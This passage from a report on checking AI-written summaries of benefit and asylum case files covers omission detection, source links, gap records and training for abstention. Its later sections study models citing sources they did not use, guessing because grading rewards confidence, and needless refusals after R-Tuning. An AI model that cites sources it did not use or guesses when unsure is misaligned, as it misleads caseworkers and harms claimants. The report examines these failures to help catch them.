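A completeness score needs a list of what the summary should contain. The most thorough example for long files comes from American civil-rights lawsuits. *ExpertLongBench* (2025) provides a list of 26 items, developed with legal researchers, such as the filing date, the parties, the remedies sought and the terms of any settlement. Dou, Mamut and Xu (2026) used that list in *GAVEL* to test 12 models on 100 cases, with files of about 32,000 to 512,000 tokens.

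For each item, a model extracts the details from the summary under test and from one written by a legal expert, and compares them. When an item has one value, the score is 1 if the two answers match, 0.5 if one contains only part of the other, and 0 if they differ. Most items have several values, which the program matches one by one. The final score pools the values from all the items.

Gemini 2.5 Pro did best. Of the checklist details in its summaries, 66.6% matched the expert's (precision), but the summaries included only 55.3% of the expert's details (recall). For ten of the 12 models, precision was at least ten points higher than recall. Gemini scored 0.97 out of 1 on filing dates but between 0 and 0.12 on the three items about settlements, which appear in few cases and usually near the end of the file. The models all date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

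The models had the checklist in their instructions, so giving a model the right list doesn't guarantee that the model will use it. Dou and colleagues got much better coverage from a method that went through the documents in portions, asked about each item separately and updated a running list. Its recall was 28 points higher on average than that of the top five models' summaries. But it also collected wrong details and kept them, because errors in one portion carried over to the next.

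The checklist was incomplete, since 78% of the experts' summaries contained facts that fitted none of the 26 items, with an average of 6.8 such facts. This supports letting a model add to an agency's checklist. The agency should score the additions separately, as Dou and colleagues did, because otherwise a model gets no credit for including a fact outside the checklist, such as that the claimant's brother filled in the form.

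An expert summary takes between one and four hours to write, so agencies will want to score completeness from the case file alone, which is much harder. GPT-5 scored 72.2 when it extracted the checklist items from expert summaries. The best method that worked directly from the case documents, using GPT-4.1, scored 46.9.

### Asking a model what is missing

The alternative that takes the least work is to give a judge the file and the summary and ask whether anything important is missing. Researchers usually report how well this works as the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the share of omissions caught against the false alarm rate as the threshold for raising a flag changes.

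The AUROC is the probability that the checker gives a higher omission score to a randomly chosen summary with an omission than to a randomly chosen one without, counting a tie as half. If two incomplete summaries score 0.9 and 0.4 and two complete ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the checker ranks three of the four possible pairs correctly, so the AUROC is 0.75. A perfect checker has an AUROC of 1, and one that guesses has an AUROC of 0.5.

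DeLucia, Huang and colleagues applied this measure to chatbots' answers to medical questions in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026). They gave three models several sets of instructions and compared the models' judgements with clinicians' on whether an answer left out something important. The AUROC ranged from 0.49 to 0.66. Clinicians would still have had to review at least 90% of all the answers to catch 90% of the incomplete ones. Worked examples in the prompt made the models flag more answers but didn't help them tell complete answers from incomplete ones. When a model and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, they fully agreed on the reasons only 24.6% of the time. An agency that compared only the verdicts would therefore overestimate how reliable its model was.

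Researchers can test this more cleanly with clinical notes because they can remove a known fact. Fox and colleagues compared notes containing one error with correct versions of the same notes. Eight judge designs ranked the correct note higher 79% to 94% of the time when the error was an added or altered statement, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was an omission. Longer reasoning improved results on omissions for some prompts, but it helped more with added statements.

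Checking for each fact separately worked better than asking once whether anything was missing. A model first lists the facts in the transcript without seeing the note, then checks whether each one appears in the note. When any absent critical fact was enough to flag a note, this method caught 24.6% of notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of correct ones. A single prompt that followed the same procedure caught 36.9% of notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6.2% of correct ones. Fox works for Composo, an evaluation company, so independent replication would be useful.

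These rates are still low for an agency. If 300 of 1,000 summaries had an omission, the method with fewer false alarms would flag about 74 of them, miss the other 226, and wrongly flag 19 complete summaries.

Fox and colleagues also tested how to combine the individual answers. Correct notes averaged 0.953 and notes with an omission averaged 0.929, a small difference because one missing fact among about 38 hardly changes an average. In one test set, at the same rate of false alarms, the rule about critical facts caught 20.6% of the omissions, while a threshold on the average caught 7.6%. For a case summary, the answer on each element of the legal test is therefore more useful than an overall percentage.

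### Changing a fact to see whether the summary depends on it

Once someone has chosen a fact to check, *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) offers a way to test, without a judge, whether a summary includes it. The method changes the fact in the source and measures whether the summary becomes less likely. In the invented file, "May" in the employer's letter could be changed to "July". A summary that mentions May would no longer fit the altered file well, but one that mentions only March would fit it about as well as before.

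Call the source X and the summary S, with pieces of text s₁ to s_T. A language model reads the source, goes through the existing summary without writing anything, and computes how probable each piece was, given the source and the pieces before it. The average log-probability is

ℓ(S | X) = (1/T) × Σ log p(s_t | X, s₁, …, s_{t−1}),

where the sum runs over all T pieces. Dividing by T stops long summaries from scoring lower just because they are long. If X′ is the source with the changed fact, the effect of the change is

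Δ = ℓ(S | X) − ℓ(S | X′).

Suppose the summary that mentions May has an average log-probability of −1.20 with the real letter and −1.50 with the altered one. Then Δ is 0.30, so the summary depends on the date. If the average for the summary that mentions only March falls from −1.20 to −1.21, Δ is 0.01, which suggests that the summary leaves out the employer's date. Since one replacement may be an odd choice, Karkehabadi and colleagues average Δ over up to three replacements.

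The researchers tested the method on 80 pairs of meeting summaries. One summary in each pair included a certain fact, and the other left it out or made it vague. For example, "nearly three quarters of primary schools" became "a large share of primary schools". With four open models as scorers, the AUROC ranged from 0.764 to 0.825. The best method that only compared texts, an entailment checker, reached 0.640, though several of the text-comparison methods were the researchers' own adaptations rather than the published versions.

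Two control experiments suggest that the method responds to the chosen fact. When the researchers shuffled which replacement went with which summary, the AUROC fell to between 0.533 and 0.553. Deleting an unrelated passage also gave results close to chance. Deleting the chosen fact worked about as well as replacing it, so writing replacements may not be worth the effort.

Changing a word in the source can make a summary less likely even if the meaning stays the same, because the summary may repeat the source's wording. In one example, replacing "simple" with "straightforward" reversed the ranking of the two summaries. As a third control, the researchers therefore measured the average effect of such paraphrases and subtracted it. The AUROC for a single replacement fell from 0.713–0.779 to 0.591–0.624, slightly below the entailment checker's 0.640. Much of the apparent advantage seems to come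 from wording rather than meaning.

This matters for case files because a good summary often rephrases the evidence. A summary that turns "I can't get to the corner shop" into "walks less than 100 metres" might appear to omit the statement, while one that copied the sentence would pass. The test also used only 3,500 characters of each source, roughly a page or two, and 12 of the 80 pairs had construction faults, although the results held without them. An agency would need a model that outputs the probabilities it assigns to an existing text. It doesn't have to be the model that wrote the summary, so an open model could check a summary written by a commercial one.

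The method's main practical limit is that someone has to name the fact first. If a checker suspects that the summary has lost the employer's date, they can search it for "May" in a few seconds. The method would be more useful for qualifications, such as the consultant's "may", where searching is less reliable. On 24 pairs of that kind, the AUROC with one replacement was 0.766.

### Learning from past summaries what matters

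A long file contains thousands of facts, and checking the summary for every one would mostly turn up trivial omissions. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) uses past practice to identify which facts matter. Hospital doctors have long written a short account of each patient's stay when the patient goes home. A model can learn what doctors thought worth including by comparing those accounts with the notes they were based on.

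Lin and colleagues studied the notes from 5,000 hospital admissions, which contained 2.9 million sentences. GPT-5-mini labelled each sentence by whether the doctor's summary stated its content directly (5.9%), reflected it indirectly (30.5%) or left it out (63.5%). The researchers then trained a much smaller model to predict whether a doctor would have included a sentence, based on the sentence and its context.

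To check a new summary, the small model ranks all the sentences in the notes and keeps the top 100. A large language model looks for each of them in the summary, and the tool reports any missing ones as possible omissions.

Two doctors reviewed each method's ten highest-ranked possible omissions for each of 25 summaries, without knowing which method had found them. At least one doctor confirmed 141 of OmitEHR's 250 as clinically meaningful, compared with 83 of 250 when a large language model rated the importance of the sentences instead. Both doctors confirmed 71 of OmitEHR's and 17 of the language model's. When a doctor rejected an item, it was usually because they considered it too unimportant to include, rather than because it was already in the summary.

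Checking one summary took 17.7 to 19.5 seconds and cost $0.03 to $0.13, depending on which large model was used. Having that model rate every sentence cost about six times as much. Labelling all the past admissions cost $678. Even at $0.13 each, checking 100,000 summaries would cost $13,000, so price is unlikely to stop an agency from using such a tool.

The share of all omissions that OmitEHR finds is unknown, because the doctors looked only at the items it flagged. It certainly misses some. The top 100 sentences contained only about half of those that GPT-5-mini labelled as belonging in the summary. Those labels are rough, as they agreed only moderately with two doctors' labels on a sample of 300 sentences. The small model was not clearly better than the large one at ranking sentences when judged by the doctors' labels. The review of the 25 summaries is therefore the stronger evidence for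 OmitEHR.

### If past officials neglected the same evidence

A benefits or asylum agency could copy this approach, since it has years of files with summaries or decision letters written by staff. But the model would learn what officials included, which may differ from what the law required them to consider. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that doctors' summaries may also miss important information.

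British officials have to give some weight to second-hand reports, such as the one from the asylum claimant's cousin, who heard that the police had come to the house. If past officials mentioned such reports in only one file out of ten, the model would learn to give them a low probability of inclusion. In a long file, the cousin's report would then fall outside the top 100 sentences, so the tool would not check for it or flag a summary that omitted it.

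The agency could then get reassuring figures because the summary and the detector both matched past practice, while claimants whose evidence officials had always overlooked would do no better than before. Consistent omissions are also harder to notice than random ones, because they don't show up when the new summaries are compared with the old.

The problem is probably more serious in adjudication than in hospitals. A doctor who leaves out an important symptom may learn of the omission when the patient gets worse. But a claimant who loses because of neglected evidence may not appeal, and then the old summary looks like a good example.

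There is still a case for using past summaries, which reflect experience with thousands of files. A general language model that rates importance from scratch also has biases that nobody chose, and in the hospital study it was a worse guide than past practice. The agency could also train only on files that experienced reviewers had checked against the legal test, and give extra weight to evidence that appeal tribunals found officials had missed. Any sentence that bears on an element of the test should go to the coverage check, regardless of its rank.

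An agency that wants to train a detector on its staff's summaries should set aside its old files now. Lin and colleagues used summaries written before language models were widely used. Once staff work from a model's draft, their summaries partly reflect the model's selection of facts, and a detector trained on them would tend to miss the model's omissions.

### What a gap score needs

COVERAGE-TRACE and OmitEHR both start from text in the source, so they can detect omissions from the summary but could find gaps in the file only by accident. For example, OmitEHR might flag the consultant's reference to the scan if the summary left it out, and a caseworker who followed it up would discover that the report was missing. But neither method could detect the five months without notes or the question nobody asked about nights, because the file contains no sentence to rank or fact to replace for either.

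A checklist designed to score completeness can still hide gaps. *ExpertLongBench* marks some of its items "if applicable", which makes sense for lawsuits, because a case without a settlement has no settlement terms to report. In a claim for the higher rate of benefit, however, the caseworker needs to know if the entry for night care is empty. A gap score therefore needs a list of what the legal test requires, with the period each item covers, and every item has to stay on the list even when the file contains nothing about it.

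A person who hasn't seen the summary then establishes the right answers by reading the file and marking each item as found, not found, unclear or in conflict. An agency that plants gaps in test files already knows the answers and can skip this step. For real files, a second reader should repeat some of the work, since people disagree about these judgements.

The agency can then calculate the share of the file's gaps that the summary reports. A statement should count only if it describes the gap correctly, so "No scan was done" would not count. The agency also needs the share of reported gaps that are real. If a summary reported all five gaps and 20 that didn't exist, it would score 1.00 on the first measure and 0.20 on the second. If a file has no gaps, the first measure is undefined, and the agency can score only the number of false reports.

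The score is only as reliable as the list used to calculate it. If the agency forgot to include night care, the invented file would appear to have four gaps instead of five, and the original summary's score would rise from 0.40 to 0.50. A tool that worked from the same list could score 1.00 without mentioning night care. To catch such omissions, the people who write the scoring list should work separately from those who wrote the tool's checklist, and start from the statute and appeals that claimants have won.

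## Linking each statement to the file

Scores for support, completeness and gaps describe how a tool performs across many summaries, but a caseworker who doubts one sentence needs to check that sentence. A source link points to the passage in the file that supports it. A caseworker can verify "The employer's letter gives May (page 400)" in seconds, but without the page number would have to search several hundred pages for the letter.

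### Three ways to make the links

In the simplest method, the model cites as it writes. Software numbers the passages of the file, and the prompt tells the model to end each sentence with the number of the passage that supports it, so a single run produces a summary with its links in place. *C²-Cite* (2026), a paper on training models to cite, points out that this method relies on the model handling the format precisely. The model also predicts the passage number as it does any other text, so it can write a wrong number as fluently as a right one.

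Another method adds the links after the summary is written. A second program searches the file for the passage that best matches each statement and attaches it. Some statements need rewriting first, because a sentence like "It got worse after that" could match many passages. *LAQuer* (2025), a study of how to trace chosen parts of a text to their sources, used GPT-4o to rewrite such parts as statements that make sense on their own.

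Linking statements to the file after the summary is written works on any summary, including one written by staff. But a search nearly always returns a best match, even for an invented statement. For "The claimant needs no care at night", it might return an interview answer about sleeping badly. The program therefore has to be able to reject its best match. A missing link is a useful warning that the file may not support the statement.

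A version that needs more computation measures what influenced the model. ContextCite removes different parts of the source, reruns the calculation and scores each source sentence for its effect on a statement. *SelfCite* (2025) turns such scores into links by dropping sentences below a threshold, merging neighbouring ones and keeping the highest scorers. It used 256 calls to the model to get the scores, which would take a lot of computation with a long file.

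*Attribute First, then Generate* (2024) reverses the order. The model first selects passages from the source, then groups those that belong in the same sentence, and then writes each sentence from its group and the sentences before it. The selected passages become the links, and a checker can inspect them before the model writes any prose. Selection is the weak point, because the summary can't include anything from a passage the model doesn't select. A gap has no passage to select, so this kind of system would write "The interviewer did not ask about care at night" only if the agency had already added an index of gaps to the file.

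All these methods can repeat errors from scanned pages, because they work from text that software extracted from the scan. Suppose the software misreads "May" in the employer's letter as "Mar". A model that cites as it writes will give March and link to the letter, a later search will confirm the link, and a system that selects passages first will quote the misreading. The link should therefore open the image of the page, where the caseworker can see the original word.

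If an interview was interpreted, the link leads to the interpreter's English rather than the claimant's words. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) warns of added inaccuracy and misinterpretation when a model summarises interviews with people whose first language isn't English. A reader can find the model's mistakes by checking the linked transcript, but to find the interpreter's, someone who speaks the claimant's language would have to listen to the recording, if there is one.

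Some statements draw on several documents. "Walking became harder over the year" might be based on a dozen entries in the doctor's notes. If the prompt allows only one citation per sentence, the model has to cite a single entry, which can't show a change. If a search looks for the single best passage after the sentence is written, it might find none that supports the whole sentence, which would then be wrongly rejected. Selecting the passages before writing works best here, because the whole group is attached to the sentence.

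### Citation precision and recall

*Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (2026) scores the links on each statement in two ways. Citation precision is the share of linked passages that contain relevant information. Citation recall is 1 if the linked passages together fully support the statement, 0.5 if they support part of it and 0 if they don't support it. F1 combines precision and recall, as it does for missing lines.

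Take the sentence "The claim form gives March and the employer's letter gives May", and assume that the medical documents don't mention either date:

| Linked passages | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim form | 1/1 = 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Claim form, doctor's notes | 1/2 = 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Claim form, employer's letter, consultant's letter | 2/3 = 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The stray link to the consultant's letter wastes a minute, but the missing link to the employer's letter is more serious because the caseworker can't confirm half of the sentence without it.

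The size of the linked passage also affects the scores. A link to the entire interview transcript would nearly always get full marks but wouldn't help the reader. A link to the single word "No" is useless without the question. *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* varies the passage size and looks for the size that gives each model the highest F1. For a transcript, an agency could start by linking to one question and its answer.

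The published results for long documents are poor. In *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025) compared citing while writing with linking afterwards, mostly on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. They define recall differently, as the share of citations on a reference list that the system found. On a set of long documents, advanced versions of both methods had an F1 of only 12%. On short factual claims, citing while writing reached 94% and linking afterwards 75%.

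Two library staff also checked samples of the output. They found citations that were fabricated or missing from the reference list in 41% of responses when the model cited as it wrote, and in 37% when a second step added the links. Saxena and colleagues recommend adding the links afterwards for high-stakes work, largely because that method had better "coverage" (74% against 27% on the short claims). But what coverage measures is unclear. The paper defines it in almost the same words as recall, but a system with a recall of 27% could not have an F1 of 94%. I wouldn't choose a method for case files on this evidence.

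Figures for legal texts are somewhat higher. In *Annotated Surrogate Retrieval for Polish Statutory Law* (2026), citation accuracy peaked at 70.3% even when the model was given the right provision. That score counted a citation as correct if it named the right article, although 69% of the reference answers specified a subdivision. The equivalent for a case file would be counting a link to the right document as correct even if it opened at the wrong page.

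*From Judgments to Issues* (2026) had a model list the authorities that courts cited in their judgments and explain why the court cited each one. After a filter removed invented citations, precision was about 72% and recall 75% to 77%. About four in five of the explanations were right. The task differs from linking a summary to a file, but the results show that a model can cite a real source and still describe it wrongly.

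Unreliable links matter most where officials can use links instead of reading the whole file, as they can when approving veterans' claims in Canada. If those links were as unreliable as the ones in the study of long documents, officials would soon learn to ignore them.

### Passages that fit and passages the model used

A link can lead to a passage that supports the statement even though the model got the statement from somewhere else. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, give the example of a model that is asked for the capital of Germany, gets the answer, Berlin, from its training, and then finds and cites a document that supports it. They call this post-rationalisation. By their definition, a citation is faithful only if the document supports the statement and helped to cause it. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026), which studies how models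 produce citations internally, calls the causal part a critical assumption that nobody has verified.

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model built to answer questions from supplied documents. They gave it Wikipedia passages and had it answer questions with citations. They then added a few words of the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of another passage and asked the question again. A model that had used the original passage would have no reason to change its citation.

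When the same statement reappeared in the new answer, the model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases if the passage came from a random document, 57% if it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% if the model had already cited it for something else.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added a control that this experiment lacked. They measured how often a model cited the same passage without the planted words. For passages the model had already cited for another sentence, this baseline was 100% by design, so even a very high rate after planting doesn't show that the planted words had an effect. In their own test, the rate after planting was 79% to 90%, below the baseline. A stricter count, limited to citations attached to the same claim, did show an effect of 11 to 20 percentage points. The 55% figure from Command R+ is therefore hard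 to interpret.

Planting four words in relevant passages that the model had ignored redirected 9% to 15% of citations on three sets of Wikipedia questions, but only 2.9% on a set based on other web text. The control rate for these passages was zero. In one case, Qwen2.5-7B correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in a Batman film and cited the article on Ledger. After the researchers added four words to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary instead, although the article on Ledger was still there.

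Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct final answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and one did three points worse on the web text. The experiment would probably have detected an improvement of seven points but could have missed a smaller one. The result is unsurprising because the reward depended on the answer, not the citation.

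A model that redirects its citation to the altered passage may simply be following the instruction to answer from the passages, since the altered passage does contain the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan did not check the cases by hand to see how often this applied.

For a caseworker deciding one claim, whether the linked passage supports the statement matters more than whether the model used it. If the employer's letter gives May and the summary reports May, the summary is right however the model arrived at it. The agency has more reason than the caseworker to care about what the model used. Suppose a model writes that a claimant "can walk only short distances" because people with back injuries often can't walk far, then links to the consultant's advice to avoid long walks. The link looks reasonable, but the model might write the same sentence about the next claimant with a bad back, whatever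 that claimant's file contains.

Links chosen by matching words can also make weak evidence look stronger. Doctors often write down what patients tell them, so the consultant's letter might repeat the claimant's statement about stopping work in March. A link to the letter would then look like independent medical confirmation of the claim form.

Wallat and colleagues regard links added after a summary is written as unfaithful by design, because the later search played no part in the writing. This is a fair criticism of links found by a new search, but not of techniques like ContextCite, which measure how much each passage influenced the summary. Whatever the method, an agency can test a link by changing the linked passage in a copy of the file and running the summary again. If the date in the employer's letter is changed from May to July and the new summary still gives May, the model took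 the date from somewhere else.

### Recording a search for something absent

The summary can link some gaps to text in the file. For the date work stopped, it can link to both documents. For the inaudible answer, it can link to the question and the typist's mark, and for the five missing months, to the entries on either side. For the missing scan report, it can link only to the consultant's reference on page 4, which can't show that the report isn't in the file. There is no text to link to for the question about night care, which nobody asked.

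A statement that something is absent needs a record of the search behind it. If the invented file has 430 pages, the record for the scan report might look like this:

| Entry | Search record |
|---|---|
| Looking for | Scan report cited in the consultant's letter (page 4) |
| Documents searched | Claim form, consultant's letter, doctor's notes, employer's letter, interview transcript |
| Pages read | 427 of 430 |
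| Pages not readable | 212–214, a faint fax among the doctor's notes |
| Words tried | scan, MRI, CT, imaging, radiology, the hospital's name |
| Questions tried | "Does this page give the findings of a scan?" "Did a radiologist write this page?" |
| Near match | Page 87, report on a wrist X-ray six years earlier |
| Result | Not found on the readable pages |

The summary needs only two sentences: "The scan report cited in the consultant's letter (page 4) is not on any readable page. Pages 212–214 are unreadable." The full record can be linked. The three faint pages could be the scan report, so the caseworker should look at them before writing to the hospital. Recording the near match on page 87 also helps prevent a colleague who remembers seeing an X-ray from thinking that the scan report has been found.

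The search program should write its record of each search from its own log, because a model asked to describe its search could list words it never tried. Even a genuine log shows only that the program gave the model a page, and the model may still have missed what was on it. Word searches don't overlook text in this way, but they miss misspellings, badly scanned words and terms in other languages.

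Without such a record, an abstention is hard to interpret. Khan and Bhuyan told their models to reply "I don't know" if the passages didn't contain the answer. On one set of 500 questions, two models with the same passages gave this reply 33% and 52% of the time, so the reply depended on the model as well as the evidence.

For night care, the record should list the topics the interviewer did cover and the other documents searched. Unasked questions are a problem in asylum cases. *An inspection of asylum casework*, a 2026 report by the UK's borders inspector, found that some officials had asked applicants to limit their answers and had not adequately explored material facts.

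### The missing references in the Home Office tool

The Home Office piloted its interview tool without source links. Some of the officials interviewed afterwards said the tool saved them little time because the summaries gave no references, according to the Home Office evaluation. Some also said they couldn't tell where in the transcript to find the information. The designers left references out to keep the pilot simple, a choice that the evaluation says "could be revisited in future".

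Simplicity is a reasonable aim for a first trial, but references to an interview could be simple too. If the questions in the transcript are numbered, the summary could give the question number after each statement. The department's policy search tool, piloted in the same year, did give references, and users said it supplied sufficient information and references for 82% of queries. (An Open Rights Group page attributes the complaint about missing references to the policy tool, but the evaluation reports it for the interview tool.)

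It isn't publicly known whether the live tool has references. The evaluation recommended that any limitations it had identified be dealt with before a full rollout. In the April 2026 answer announcing that the tool was operational, Norris described a "concise summary document" and did not mention references. Open Rights Group's findings from October don't report any change, and the inspector's report discusses the policy tool but not the summaries. None of these documents set out to describe the layout of a summary, so these omissions are only weak evidence about whether the tool has references.

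Illingworth argued in October 2026 that a caseworker who suspected an error could not trace it. This claim is based on the pilot evaluation, so it may be out of date. The tool's unpublished prompts might show whether it still holds, as might the updated evaluations that Bot Mutiny reports the Home Office has promised to publish.

### Omissions have no links

A caseworker can miss a conflict in the file even when the summary's links are perfect. If the summary gives only the March date and links it to the claim form, precision and recall are both 1.00, but there is no link to the employer's letter that conflicts with that date.

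Software could also list the documents that no statement links to. With five documents in the file, the employer's letter would stand out. But the doctor's notes run to hundreds of pages, and a good summary would link to only a few of them. Finding an important page that the summary missed requires a checklist or an omission detector.

Longer files make the problem worse. In Dou and colleagues' tests on lawsuits, the average length of experts' summaries grew from 470 words for the shortest files to 1,339 for the longest, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's grew only from 405 to 560. The share of Gemini's details that matched the expert's rose from 63% to 68%, but the share of the expert's details that Gemini included fell from 64% to 48%. Links in the summaries of the longest files would have helped a reader check the details Gemini included, but not find the 52% of the expert's details that it left out.

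## Training a model to report gaps, and testing that it does

Source links, checklists and indexes work around a model's existing behaviour, but further training can change that behaviour. An agency that trains a model further, or asks its supplier to, is working against earlier training that probably pushed the model towards guessing.

### Why ordinary training rewards guessing

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and nothing for any other response, including "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, proves that abstaining is never the best response under such grading, however unsure the test-taker is. A model that always guesses therefore scores higher than an otherwise similar model that admits when it is unsure. Nine of the ten popular tests the paper examines give no credit for admitting ignorance.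 The tenth grades responses from 1 to 10, but "I don't know" can still score lower than a fair answer that contains invented facts.

Ravikumar (2026) points out in *The Missing "I Don't Know"* that these scores can affect a model during or after training. Developers also use some tests as training material, so the model directly earns reward for producing an answer. Other tests only influence which version a developer releases.

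Human raters may add to the problem. Developers often ask people which of two answers they prefer, then train a separate program, called a reward model, to predict those choices. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), citing earlier work, reports that raters tend to prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. A rater who doesn't have the employer's letter could easily prefer "The claimant stopped work in March" to a longer sentence with both dates.

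Kalai and colleagues propose the scoring rule with an announced confidence threshold. At a threshold of 75%, the penalty for a wrong answer should be 3 points; the paper prints 2, which would lower the threshold to 67%. Later evidence suggests that stating the threshold isn't enough. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) put general-knowledge questions to 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With the threshold at 75%, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point.

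Larger models seem to do somewhat better. Moon reports that four leading models in a later case study by Kalai's group abstained more as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four scored worse than a model that always abstained.

Ravikumar thinks that better scoring is necessary but not sufficient, and limits the proposal to questions with short, definite answers. How to score longer text, such as a case summary, remains open. Ravikumar also accepts that training for honesty has already reduced the problem in deployed models, so an agency should test its model before paying to retrain it.

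### Making planted gaps

For either purpose the agency needs files in which it knows where the gaps are. It can start from a complete file, in which two readers have found a clear answer to every element of the legal test. Somebody then changes one thing in a copy and writes the right summary for both versions. With a complete version of the invented disability file, the pairs might look like this:

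| Change to the copy | Summary of the complete file | Summary of the changed copy |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the scan report | "The scan report (page 5) describes a prolapsed disc." | "The scan report cited in the consultant's letter (page 4) is not in the file." |
| Cut five months of medical notes | "The doctor's notes have entries for every month." | "The doctor's notes have no entries for five months. The file does not show whether the printout is complete." |
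| Blur the answer about walking | "The claimant says they can walk about 100 metres." | "The interviewer asked how far the claimant can walk. The answer is inaudible." |
| Change March to May in the employer's letter | "The claim form and the employer's letter both give March." | "The claim form gives March and the employer's letter gives May." |
| Delete the exchange about nights | "The claimant says they need help twice a night." | "The interviewer did not ask about care at night, and no other document mentions it." |

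The main danger is labelling a file wrongly. If the consultant's letter quotes the scan's findings, removing the scan report leaves the findings in the file, and the summary should give them and attribute them to the letter. A word search won't settle whether the information is still there. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) builds 800 matched pairs of answerable and unanswerable questions. It describes correcting an earlier version that could count a question as answerable because the answer's words appeared somewhere in a shortened passage, even if the relevant sentence had gone. A second reader should therefore check every changed file without knowing what the first person changed.

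Editing can also leave traces. If page numbers jump from 4 to 6 only where somebody has planted a gap, a model can learn to report a gap at every jump and still fail to notice a missing report in an ordinary file. The agency can make harmless edits to the complete version, such as removing a duplicate cover letter, so that page numbers jump there too.

Gaps should vary in how hard they are to spot. *RefusalBench* (2025) has recipes for contradictions of different severity. In a severe one, a company reports revenue of $2 billion and a separate filing shows $20 million. A March date that conflicts with a May date hundreds of pages away is harder to spot. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) uses one dataset in which a supporting document is missing and another in which plausible but irrelevant passages replace the evidence. In a case file, the equivalent of the second would be to swap the scan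 report for one about an old wrist injury.

Changing the question takes less work than changing the documents. *InSight-doc* (2026) makes small changes to questions that can be answered from a document, then uses a verifier to keep only those that have become unanswerable. The model is trained to say that the document lacks the information. An agency could similarly add to a file's checklist an element that the file doesn't cover. This would give the model practice at reporting questions that were never asked, but not missing pages or conflicting letters.

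All the copies of one claimant's file have to be in either the training set or the test set, not split between them. Otherwise the model could do well on the test because it has already seen the same consultant's letter with the same report missing. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) applies this rule to maths problems by grouping all variants of an original question into one family. Its development set has 165 items from only 100 families.

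### Learning from examples

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning. The model receives a file and the correct summary, and training adjusts its parameters to make each word of that summary more likely. Each planted gap supplies two examples, one with a gap statement and one without.

In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) compared this method with several others on Qwen2.5 3B, a small open model. They used about 4,600 training examples written by a larger model, DeepSeek-V3. When a question lacked necessary information, the target response was to abstain and then identify what was missing. The larger fine-tuning set in the table below also included worked answers to the questions they used for reinforcement learning.

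| Method | Answerable: right | Answerable: needless "I don't know" | Unanswerable: abstained | Unanswerable: also identified what was missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| Five examples in the prompt | 50.4% | 23.2% | 59.2% | 44.4% |
| Fine-tuning | 55.4% | 17.3% | 51.9% | 37.0% |
| Fine-tuning on the larger set | 47.1% | 24.1% | 78.4% | 63.6% |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |

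Putting five examples in the prompt achieved most of what fine-tuning did, so an agency should try that first. The final column matters most for case files because it shows how often the model identified the missing information. Before training, it almost never did. Afterwards it did so more often than DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model that scored 46.5%. But this kind of training doesn't turn a small model into a good one. The trained model still failed to identify the missing information for nearly half of the unanswerable questions, and it answered only 57% of the answerable ones correctly, against 79% for DeepSeek-R1.

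Fine-tuning can also teach a model to say "I don't know" without teaching it when to say so. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested an older method, R-Tuning, which trains a model to answer "I don't know" to any question it got wrong in all 256 attempts. After they trained Llama 3.1 8B this way on factual questions, it abstained on 91% of a set of school maths problems and solved 2.4%. The original model had solved 83%. A summary tool with the same fault would write "not in the file" under most headings.

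### Learning from comparisons

Preference training shows the model a good and a bad summary of the same file. The usual method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), needs no reward model. Let x be the file, y⁺ the preferred summary and y⁻ the rejected one. Let π be the model in training and π₀ a frozen copy from before training. DPO minimises

−log σ(β × [log(π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x))]),

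where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and β is a setting that controls how hard training pulls the model away from the frozen copy. At the start the two models are identical, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose that after some training the log-probability of the good summary has risen by 2 and that of the bad one has fallen by 3. The bracket is then 5. With β = 0.1, the loss is −log σ(0.5), or about 0.47.

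The loss depends only on the difference between the changes in the two summaries' log-probabilities. If the good summary's log-probability had fallen by 1 and the bad one's by 6, the loss would be the same, although the model would have become less likely to write either. The agency should therefore check that gap statements become more probable during training.

*TrueBrief* uses summaries without invented content as the preferred text and versions with invented content as the rejected text, sometimes several for each source. For the copy with no scan report, the preferred sentence would say that the report is missing, and one rejected sentence could be "A scan confirmed the injury." The complete file also needs a pair, in which the preferred sentence gives the scan's findings and the rejected one says that the report is missing. Without this second pair, the preferred sentence would always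 be the one reporting a gap, and the model could learn to prefer such sentences whatever the file contained.

The rejected summary should also be about as long and detailed as the preferred one. Otherwise the model may learn to write shorter summaries, which invent less but leave out more. *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation* (2026) addresses this problem in summaries of patient records. Its method generates several candidate summaries for each record, scores their claims with a verifier, and chooses pairs in a way that controls how much of the record they cover.

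### Learning from rewards

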